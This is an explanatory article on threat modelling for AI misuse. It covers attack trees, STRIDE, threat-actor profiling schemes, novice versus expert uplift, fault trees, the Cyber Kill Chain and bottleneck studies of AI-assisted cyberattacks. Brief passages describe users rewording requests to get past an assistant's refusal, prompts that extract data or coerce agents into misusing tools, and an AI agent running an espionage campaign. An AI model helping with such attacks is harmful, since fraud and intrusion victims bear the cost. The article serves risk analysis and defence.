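# Threat modelling for the misuse of advanced AI: methods, common errors and use by small teams

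## What threat modelling is and how it came to AI misuse

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance who could cause a harm, how, with what help, and what obstacles they would face. The written result is called a threat model. Software engineers shaped the practice in the 1990s to find weaknesses in their own products. AI developers, governments and researchers have since adapted it to the misuse of capable AI systems. Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and ordinary fraud as misuse.

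The older software tools still supply much of the vocabulary, but some of their assumptions fail once the worry is misuse.

### Tools from software security

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The branches below an OR node are alternatives, such as cutting the safe open or learning the combination, while those below an AND node are steps the attacker must all complete. An analyst can put a cost on each of the lowest branches and work upwards, because an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to the person who knew the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to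 $80,000, a different attack, costing $60,000, became the cheapest.

Schneier wrote that the word "security" has no meaning until someone asks "Secure from whom?", so an attack tree has to be analysed with a particular attacker in mind. Organised criminals will spend heavily and risk prison, while bored graduate students testing a system for fun will usually not bribe anyone. The same tree therefore leads to different conclusions for different attackers.

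Earlier in 1999 Microsoft's product teams had received a checklist. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, sorted threats into six types whose initials spell STRIDE:

- spoofing, or passing as another user
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or doing something and being able to deny it
- information disclosure
- denial of service, or making a system unusable
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers the system should have withheld

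The paper ran in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade, according to Adam Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*. Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, later described how teams used the list. They drew a diagram of how data moves through a product, then went through the six types for each element. In *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (2008), he considered this routine usable by non-experts. The types overlap a good deal, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges, but this is a minor problem because the list is only meant to help people remember which threats to consider.

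Shostack reduced the method to four questions, which he refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. "What are we working on?" gets everyone looking at the same sketch and keeps attention on the part that people are currently changing. "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people can answer it without knowing STRIDE. A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by fixing the problem, dropping a feature, passing the risk to someone else or accepting it. "Did we do a good job?" covers both whether the exercise found real problems and whether it was worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, softens the last question to a "good enough" job. Shostack has doubts about the change because "good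 enough" is hard to define.

### Threats to a system and threats through it

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as anything that could have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, meaning its files, its settings or the data it sends, so the victim is the system. Suppose a customer uses an AI writing assistant to draft letters to pensioners in the name of a repairs company that does not exist. He logs in under his own account and alters no data. The provider's logs record every request he makes, and other customers notice nothing. None of the six STRIDE types has occurred. The assistant has worked as its maker intended, and the people harmed have never used it.

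People use "threat modelling" both for threats *to* an AI system, such as theft of the model or corruption of its training data, and for threats *through* one, meaning harm that someone does to a third party with the system's help. They often don't say which they mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to cover both vulnerabilities in an AI system and ways people could misuse it. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* covers how a system could help an adversary, but most of its examples concern the system itself, such as someone extracting sensitive data with crafted prompts or coercing an AI agent into misusing its tools. Readers of an AI threat model should check which kind it is before drawing conclusions from it.

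The two kinds do overlap. If the assistant refuses to write the letter and the customer gets past the refusal by rewording his request, he has attacked the system, and a software engineer might well classify that as elevation of privilege. In misuse analysis, it is one step towards stealing money from a pensioner's bank account.

The work differs between the two kinds of threat more than the shared name suggests, most plainly in how much the developer controls. Shostack's "we" implies that the people asking what can go wrong can change the thing that might go wrong. The assistant's developer can change the assistant, but has no say over the pensioner's bank or the post. The developer loses control of the assistant too if it releases the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then download, run and alter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*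 (Zhang, 2026) strongly emphasises that a developer cannot recall weights or monitor their use, so it has to reason about adversaries before release.

It is harder to know where to begin with a general-purpose AI system than with an ordinary product, because an engineer can list a product's files, accounts and connections, but nobody can list everything the system might help a person do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes two starting points. Analysts can start from a terrible outcome and ask how AI might help bring it about, or start from what a model can do and project how someone might abuse it. The Forum recommends combining them, since working only from known outcomes will miss new ones and working only from abilities produces an endless list.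 It also points out that useful and dangerous abilities lie close together. Writing an honest charity appeal takes much the same skill as writing a swindler's letter, so removing that skill from the assistant is rarely a good solution.

Probably the hardest change in applying threat modelling to AI misuse is that the attackers have not yet acted. Security teams have detailed catalogues of how intruders proceed, but Zhang observes that these were compiled from past attacks. An unreleased AI model has no past attacks, so the analyst has to describe the attacker from general knowledge of what such people want and can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that STRIDE and related methods assume threats with fairly stable characteristics, whereas AI abilities change quickly, and that these methods cannot trace how a particular AI ability makes a particular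 attack possible. They count five research traditions that now contribute to AI risk modelling, including nuclear safety engineering and the study of catastrophic risk, and think none of the five is sufficient alone.

### The basic terms, in one example

The scam letters illustrate the basic terms of threat modelling. The *threat actor* is the person or group the analyst assumes is attempting the harm, with stated skills, resources and time. Here that is the customer, and suppose he works alone, writes the pensioners' language badly, and has a month and a few hundred pounds. The *threat pathway* is the sequence of steps that leads from his access to the assistant to somebody's loss. He chooses recipients, writes the letters, sends them, answers the people who reply and collects the money.

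The *baseline* is what he could do without this assistant. It is well above zero, because he could copy an old letter or pay a friend to write one. *Uplift* is how much access to the assistant improves his performance. If he writes fifty passable letters a day instead of five, that is a tenfold uplift in writing. The amount of fraud may not rise tenfold, because he still has to deal with the replies and get hold of the money.

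A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Examples include the assistant's refusal to write the letter and the provider's monitoring for accounts that send hundreds of near-identical appeals. A bank's hold on a first payment to a stranger is also a safeguard, but the provider can neither put it in place nor rely on it.

Bengio and colleagues define a *hazard* as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. An assistant that writes convincing letters for a swindler is a hazard. Assessing the risk also requires estimating how likely people are to lose money this way and how much they would lose. If banks stop most of these payments, the risk is smaller, even though the letters are just as convincing. *Marginal risk* is the risk this assistant adds beyond what existing models and other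 tools already make possible.

Fraud of this sort is a growing part of misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI-made audio or video of real people, as becoming more common and more varied. Most published threat models, however, are about other harms. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, concentrate on harms that are severe, large in scale and hard to reverse, chiefly mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks.

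### Evaluation, red teaming, forecasting and safety cases

Threat modelling is closely related to four other activities, and people often confuse them. Bengio and colleagues list threat modelling and forecasting among the methods for identifying risks, and model evaluation, red teaming and safety cases among the methods for analysing them. The division is loose even in their account, because they also count tests for dangerous abilities as part of identifying risks. In practice, the activities differ in the questions they can be used to answer.

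A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For the writing assistant, it might be a hundred letter-writing tasks with an overall score. That score doesn't show who would send such letters or whether they would bring in money. Evaluators use the threat model to decide which tasks matter and whose abilities to compare the results with, and threat modellers use the results to judge whether the AI model can help at a given step. Zhang complains that evaluators routinely leave their assumptions about the threat actor unstated, and wants them to write the assumptions down beforehand, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The complaint seems fair, because two teams with different attackers in mind can run the same test and reach opposite conclusions without noticing why.

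In red teaming, a group of people or an automated system plays the adversary and searches for weaknesses or opportunities for misuse, changing tactics as it learns how the system under test behaves. The red team needs a threat model to know which adversary to play, because security professionals with a month to work are a poor stand-in for a lone swindler. Red teaming can find attack routes that nobody had identified and show that a safeguard assumed in the threat model does not hold. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

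Forecasting uses past and present data to predict whether and when something will happen. A forecaster might estimate how many people will attempt AI-written letter fraud next year, or when a free AI model will write as well as the paid one. Most threat models are conditional, describing how an attempt would go if someone with certain means made it, and where it would probably fail. The Frontier Model Forum lists forecasting studies among the tools that threat modellers use, mostly to project when abilities will arrive. Threat models also help forecasters, because a forecaster who asks for the probability of "AI-enabled fraud" will get vague answers until a threat model defines the phrase.

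A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The threat model lists the pathways by which harm could come about, and whoever writes the safety case uses evaluations, red-team results and forecasts to argue that harm through those pathways will not happen, or will happen too rarely to rule out release. If the threat model omits a pathway, the safety case will omit it too and will look just as convincing. Writing the safety case can also help the threat modeller, because it exposes steps where everyone assumed there was a safeguard but nobody had tested one.

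### Who does this work in 2026

The companies that build the most capable models do a good deal of the threat modelling themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that Meta uses threat modelling exercises to anticipate misuse of its models, and that Anthropic requires threat modelling under one of its deployment standards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers do research in-house, commission outside specialists and draw on findings from independent researchers and universities.

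Governments contribute through technical institutes such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on threat modelling for both software and AI misuse. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) is draft NIST guidance on software. In 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute issued *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second draft of voluntary advice on AI misuse.

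Independent research groups work mostly on method. Jackson and ten colleagues come from organisations such as SaferAI, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

Small teams and individuals also do threat modelling. Zhang's study of threat actors began as a master's project at Tsinghua University. The Threat Modeling Manifesto encourages this, saying that the people who should threat model are "You. Everyone." and warning against the belief that it takes a special kind of mind. But the manifesto was meant for people examining their own systems. Shostack's paper on power in threat modelling distinguishes a system's creators from outside analysts, such as scientists or consumers, who have different information, skills and choices. A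 small team studying a commercial model is usually an outsider. It cannot read the provider's logs, may not know which safeguards are running, and has to persuade someone else to act on what it finds.

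## Specifying the threat actor

Developers generally want their misuse tests to be realistic. Microsoft writes that evaluators' effort should reflect attackers' resources, OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to manage, and Meta wants to model competent adversaries with an incentive to succeed. Zhang, who collected these statements, points out that nobody can check whether a developer has met such an aim until the developer says who the attacker is: "Realism is an actor-relative property". For example, an hour with a plain chat window is a realistic test of what a bored teenager could do, but not of what a gang with its own programmer could do.

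The appropriate way to score a model also depends on the actor. Evaluators often let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this score "pass@5" for five attempts and "pass@100" for a hundred. If a model succeeds on 2% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, with five attempts and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, with a hundred. Zhang asks which score better reflects the time and money an actor has. An actor who cannot tell good attempts from bad ones gets little benefit from an 87% chance that at least one is good.

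A finding is much more useful when it specifies the threat actor. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Without the quoted phrase, a reader could not tell whether the concern was a government or an individual working alone.

### Actors in developers' safety policies

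Zhang copied out every description of a threat actor from the safety policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. The survey covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Eight developers describe an actor for at least one of these two harms, and the other four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) describe none.

The count of eight is generous, because some of the passages in Zhang's table barely describe a person. One of G42's entries lists techniques for getting better performance from a model, and Meta's only cyber entry concerns how long a task would take a team of human experts.

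Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most exact description. Its 2024 policy describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million to spend on computing, which is specific enough that an evaluator could design a test from it. The cyber section of Microsoft's policy refers to "low-skilled" and "low-to-medium skilled" actors without defining either, so two evaluators could both follow the policy and recruit quite different people. Microsoft is clearer about weapons, where it defines an expert as someone with a PhD-level education in a related field.

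Companies can also mean different people by the same word, such as "novice". OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, G42 means someone with only introductory biology experience, and Amazon means "a non-subject matter expert", which could include a professor of physics.

Developers that release model weights for anyone to download have published the least. Zhang finds that DeepSeek and MiniMax, for example, have made few disclosures of this kind. The two groups overlap, since OpenAI, one of the eight, released an open-weight model in August 2025. Zhang suggests that the strategy of open-weight developers, who lose control of a model on release, may be as undeveloped as their public language. This is a guess, because a company can do such work privately.

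### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. A complete profile gives a tier, or a range of tiers, for every attribute.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What it helps evaluators decide |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts an existing service; runs own copy of a model; builds tools around models; alters a model's weights; makes breakthroughs | How hard to push the model for its best performance |
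| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts; has some specific expertise; works and solves problems independently; has intuitive mastery | Which steps to supply as hints |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people; a group of up to 12; up to 30 with defined roles; up to 100 under central command; a larger institution | How many people and sessions to include |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities | Which tools and equipment to provide |
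| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | How much to spend on running the model |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | How long to run the test, including time to get used to it |

The 29 tiers allow 12,500 profiles, and no developer will test more than a handful. The scheme is more useful as a form to fill in, because a blank row shows that the evaluators have not considered a factor such as money. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when evaluators pay for them to generate more text. A low-budget test therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could do.

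The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. For money, Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The top tier is based on very few cases, including the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million in today's money. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned before acting with how long intruders stayed inside a computer network before anyone noticed them. Zhang acknowledges that these two measurements do not match and treats both as rough proxies.

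Two example profiles show how the scheme distinguishes actors who could both be called "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone and has months available, real knowledge of the field and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with more money and more skill with AI, but only about a week and little knowledge of its targets. Zhang would test the researcher's case with planning tasks and participants trained to doctoral level. The group's case would be tested over several sessions to measure how much the model speeds up research on targets.

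Zhang's own profiles show that the tiers are not easy to apply. Zhang puts the researcher in the tier for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but is in the tier for actors who own theirs. Zhang did not test whether two analysts would give the same actor the same tiers. It would be worth finding out before anyone sets up the public registry of profiles and results that Zhang recommends.

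The scheme also leaves out motive. Schneier's organised criminals and bored graduate students differ partly in what they are willing to risk, and none of the six attributes captures that. A profile describes what an actor could do, so the analyst has to judge separately whether the actor would try.

Zhang argues that developers can use a shared scheme to describe attackers even if they disagree about who the attacker is, and that doing so would let readers see where they differ. This is a reply to developers who may object that a shared scheme would force them all to adopt the same threat model.

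### RAND's levels and the STIX vocabulary

Two older schemes come from computer security. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published five levels of "operational capacity" to describe who might steal a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same levels to the theft of research ideas. Each level describes an operation roughly comparable to the following:

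| Level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

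These levels are quick to use because a single label sets headcount, skill, time and money together. But a real actor may be high on one and low on another. Zhang's graduate researcher has the budget of OC1 and the patience of OC3. The skill the levels describe is also mostly skill at breaking into organisations, so they are of little use for describing a chemist or a persuasive swindler.

RAND grouped attackers into levels with defenders in mind. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, who have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put both in one level because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That makes sense for a security budget, but in a misuse test it would mix two kinds of actor who need very different help from a model.

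The other scheme is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format security teams use to share information about attacks. The version from the standards body OASIS (2025) has thirteen types of actor, such as activist, spy and disgruntled insider. It also has seven roles, such as director and sponsor, and seven skill levels, from "none" to "strategic". Zhang adapted the skill levels for the technical sophistication tiers.

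OASIS keeps skill separate from resources because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the resources of a crime ring. Towards the top of the skill scale, though, the levels also imply resources, since an "innovator" is typically well funded and works in a team, and "strategic" means a state. The actor types give some indication of motive, which Zhang's attributes lack. But analysts mostly use STIX labels to tag attackers they have already observed, and the labels don't include figures for time or budget that an evaluator could use to design a test.

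### One result, two actors

In a hypothetical test, the writing assistant that the swindler used on pensioners persuades a wary pensioner to agree to pay in 30 of 100 simulated exchanges.

Suppose first that the actor is the lone swindler. He can keep up 20 exchanges a month, and his own clumsy letters persuade one person in ten, so he collects two payments. With the assistant, six people agree to pay, but the bank blocks his only account after two payments, so he steals no more than before.

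Now suppose the actor is a group of five practised fraudsters with enough accounts to take 100 payments a month. Their own letters persuade 40% of recipients, and they can manage 50 exchanges a month, which brings in 20 payments. The assistant's letters persuade only 30%, but with its help the group can run 300 exchanges a month, which brings in 90 payments.

The assistant adds no thefts for the swindler and 70 a month for the group, but an evaluator who compared only the rates of persuasion would conclude that it helps the swindler a great deal and the group not at all. The group's extra thefts come from its accounts and its ability to handle more exchanges, neither of which the test measured. A developer who considered only the swindler might reasonably release the assistant as it is, while one who considered the group would probably want to limit how many exchanges a customer can run.

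*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such cases using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The actor's money, expertise, equipment and other resources form part of the ladder, and AI adds rungs. This helps explain why the same model can matter enormously to one actor and hardly at all to another. However, the metaphor treats different kinds of resources as interchangeable, and extra writing skill did not make up for the swindler's missing bank accounts.

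### Whether novice or expert uplift matters more

With different numbers, the novice would have been the greater worry. In biosecurity, people disagree about whether evaluators should worry more about uplift to novices or to experts.

One argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, including 50,000 specialists in some dangerous field, and one person in a million in each group would attempt a mass killing. There would be about 50 willing novices and 0.05 willing specialists, so the same increase in the chance of success would add about a thousand times as many expected successful attacks among novices.

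AI may also make up for missing knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who spent up to 13 hours on computer-based biology tasks with AI models beat the expert baselines on several benchmarks. The researchers conclude that more people can now get enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse.

Those more worried about experts reply that nearly all the willing novices would fail with or without help. An expert has fewer steps left to learn and can make use of an imperfect answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with novices, notes that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can judge a model's answers and ask more precise questions.

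History seems to support the concern about experts. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes relied on members with scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. But both cases predate AI that could help novices, so they are weak evidence about what novices could do now.

The argument from timing is stronger. If experts can exploit a new ability before novices can, expert uplift is an early warning, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed will notice the danger late. The argument is convincing where using the model's output takes judgement, but less so where the model supplies an ordinary skill that experts already have. For example, an assistant that writes passable letters helps a poor writer long before it writes better than a good one, although it may still save the good writer time.

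Much of the disagreement depends on how likely novices are to succeed with a model's help, which is very hard to measure. Suppose a model raises specialists' chance of success from 10% to 30%. With 0.05 willing specialists, that adds 0.01 expected successes. If the same model raises the chance for 50 willing novices from zero to one in 10,000, it adds 0.005, half as much. If it raises their chance to one in 1,000, it adds 0.05, five times as much as for the specialists. A trial of ordinary size cannot distinguish these two cases, because even if 300 novices all failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

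The assumption of equal willingness is also shaky. Novices who expect to fail may not try until a model makes success look possible, and specialists may differ from everyone else in ways nobody has measured. Some successes are also more harmful than others. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents as able to "raise the floor" for less experienced users and "raise the ceiling" for experts. If the higher ceiling lets experts carry out worse attacks, a count of successes will understate the danger they pose.

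Arguing only about novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. Zhang draws on research into weapons programmes that describes "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons development. They have less to learn than novices and are probably more numerous than experts, so AI could make the most difference to them.

CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model. That would be expensive, so most evaluators will have to choose which actors to test. The choice matters most when a developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised to add safeguards. If the threshold refers only to novices, the model could give experts a great deal of help without crossing it. In the policies Zhang surveyed, Anthropic reduces this problem for weapons by naming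 both people with basic technical backgrounds and, for novel weapons, teams with expert backing.

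## Tracing the path from a model to a harm

Once analysts have chosen a threat actor, they have to work out what that actor would need to do between opening the model and causing the harm. Safety engineers have long laid out such sequences for reactors and aircraft, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts their methods to AI. Unlike a valve that sticks by accident, an adversary who fails at one step looks for another way, so the adapted methods have to allow for that.

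### Working backwards and forwards

Fault tree analysis starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), analysts write down an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine, and ask what would cause it. They then ask the same about each cause until they reach causes that need no further explanation. In a misuse model the unwanted event is the attacker's success, so the result looks much like Schneier's attack tree for the safe.

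A simple diagram might have a box marked "harm" at the top. An AND gate connects it to three boxes below, A, B and C, all of which the attacker needs. An OR gate connects B to two alternatives, B1 and B2. The attacker can therefore reach the harm through A, B1 and C or through A, B2 and C. NASA calls each of these combinations a "minimal cut set", a smallest set of events that together cause the event at the top. If any event in the set doesn't happen, that route no longer works.

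A safeguard on A stops both routes, whereas a safeguard on B1 may only send the attacker to B2. Similarly, if a model makes B1 easy for someone who could already manage B2, it hardly makes the harm more likely. Help with A or C matters more, because the attacker has no substitute for either.

Steps below an AND gate can also affect one another. When they do, NASA advises analysts to label the second box "B, given that A has happened". For example, a pensioner who has replied to a clumsy letter is probably less suspicious than most, so the swindler is more likely to get money from people who reply than from pensioners in general.

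Event tree analysis works the other way, from a first event to its possible consequences. Suppose the writing assistant produces a false repair bill. The pensioner may throw it away, show it to her daughter or reply. If she replies, she may pay, or she may refuse to pay but give away her bank details, which the swindler can sell. An analyst who worked backwards from "pensioner pays a false bill" would miss the loss of her bank details. But the branches of an event tree multiply quickly, and most don't lead to important consequences.

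Developers seem to work mostly backwards, from the harm to the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. Companies then write scenarios that specify the actor, the steps and the likely damage, and mark the steps where an attacker would need AI or gain a good deal from it.

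### Templates from past attacks

Analysts of cyberattacks usually start from an existing model of how an attack unfolds. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin divided a network intrusion into seven phases, drawing on attacks that their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin, had observed up to 2010. Their sequence, the Cyber Kill Chain, runs from researching a target, through preparing and delivering malicious software, to controlling the victim's machine and stealing or damaging data. They meant it for defenders and listed the tools that could detect or block an intruder at each phase.

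In fault tree terms, the seven phases sit below a single AND gate. Hutchins and his co-authors therefore argued that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain". This is true only if the mitigation blocks every way of completing a phase. For example, a filter for email attachments does not stop delivery through infected websites or USB drives, which their paper also lists as common methods.

ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE, supplies many of those alternatives. It is a grid in which each column is headed by a "tactic", a short-term goal such as getting into a network, and lists the "techniques" that attackers have used to reach that goal. The October version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that the Kill Chain is too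 general to show which actions an attacker takes, while databases of software flaws are too detailed to show why anyone would use a given flaw. ATT&CK is meant to fall between the two. MITRE developed it for exercises in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them.

Both templates come from past attacks, as Zhang noted of such catalogues, and the record of those attacks is incomplete. ATT&CK draws largely on publicly reported incidents, but Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of incidents never become public.

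Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, mapped the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Every one of the 13,873 actions they observed had a place in the ATT&CK catalogue, but the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent carrying out many stages of an attack in sequence and choosing the next action without human input. This use of an agent set apart the most serious case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk, but Anthropic gave them the maximum risk score of 100. The score partly measures how much the model contributed, so an operation run largely by AI was likely to rank high.

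The October 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue added AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. An analyst who relied only on the catalogue would have learned of these methods after someone had already used them.

### Finding the bottlenecks

After listing the steps in an attack, an analyst still has to work out which ones matter most. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, looks for the steps that take attackers the most time, effort or money. It argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could greatly reduce what those steps require. Finding an unknown software flaw, for instance, can take experts months.

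The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and added Google's wider records of cyber incidents. The number of attempts is weak evidence of how often AI helped. The team then chose seven types of attack to represent the rest, favouring types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The seven include phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages, and denial of service. The researchers compare the set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. By estimating the cost of the same attacks for each new model, they hope to see whether attacks are getting cheaper.

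To find the expensive steps, they studied detailed reconstructions of past breaches and then surveyed ten of Google's specialists in offensive security. The survey covered thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional damage. Each specialist took two cases and estimated the days of work and the money each phase would take if a Google security expert of average skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

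| Kill Chain phase | Cases in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or damaging data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (getting the software to run) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing it remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
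| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |

The paper describes these averages as covering only the cases in which a phase was a bottleneck. That cannot be right for the last four, which are below 10%. The shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all thirteen cases. In that case, if AI halved the cost of weaponisation, a typical attack would become about 18% cheaper, whereas making installation free would save only 3%.

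The 10% threshold is fairly low. An even split among seven phases would give each about 14%, and the table implies 34 bottlenecks in thirteen attacks, or between two and three per attack. Single cases can also change the averages a lot. Excluding the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign lowers the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500.

The team then chose 50 hacking challenges that tested the skills relevant to these bottlenecks. The challenges came from a private collection, so they were unlikely to be in the model's training data. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and 30% at developing malicious software, but only 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI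 at the time mainly added speed and scale and would not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also thought that evaluators had neglected evasion and maintaining access to a network.

The study planned to give each model a "cost differential score", based on how much time it saved, how often it succeeded, how much skill its user still needed and how easily it could repeat the task. But it published only solve rates and a colour-coded chart of where costs might fall, with no dollar estimate for any phase. A model that solves 30% of malware challenges has not made malware 30% cheaper, because someone still has to tell the good attempts from the bad and finish the job. Some of the rates may also depend on very few challenges, since one success in nine would give 11% and one in sixteen would give 6%.

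Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date, so the cost shares are now more useful than the solve rates. But the shares come from ten people at one company who were imagining a colleague at work, and a novice would get stuck in different places. The thirteen cases were also notable attacks that got a long way, so they are weak evidence of where most attempts fail.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer to identify bottlenecks by looking for the steps least likely to succeed rather than by cost, an approach they think may apply to more kinds of harm. The lone swindler's bank account illustrates the difference. It would not count as a bottleneck under the 10% rule because it costs him nothing to use, but he can't steal any more once the bank has blocked it.

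A third definition of a bottleneck is based on speed. *Constraint Migration* (2026) models a cyber operation as a series of stages whose overall speed is limited by the slowest. Speeding up any other stage doesn't make the operation faster, and if two stages tie for slowest, both have to improve. But under the DeepMind approach, a saving at any phase makes the attack cheaper. Whichever definition analysts use, relieving one bottleneck makes another step the main obstacle, so they have to repeat the analysis as models improve. Few have done so. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed bottleneck analysis and a shared dataset tracing how capability led to damage in past operations as open projects.

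### How finely to split a pathway

"The pensioner pays" could be one step or several: she opens the letter, believes the company exists, believes her roof needs repair and accepts the price. Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI discuss how finely to divide the steps. Experts find small steps easier to judge, and evaluators can often match a small step to a particular test. A detailed pathway also shows which step a safeguard would affect and where more research would reduce uncertainty most.

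The drawback is that every split commits the analyst to a particular way of causing the harm. An expert who judges whether a pensioner will pay can allow for tricks that nobody has written down. If the question is instead whether she "believes that the company exists", the answer leaves out any swindler who never mentions a company. Experts may also picture different mechanisms, so that if one imagines a printed invoice when judging the first step and another imagines a phone call when judging the last, their combined answers describe a fraud that neither had in mind. Detailed models also take more of busy specialists' time, since every extra step means more questions.

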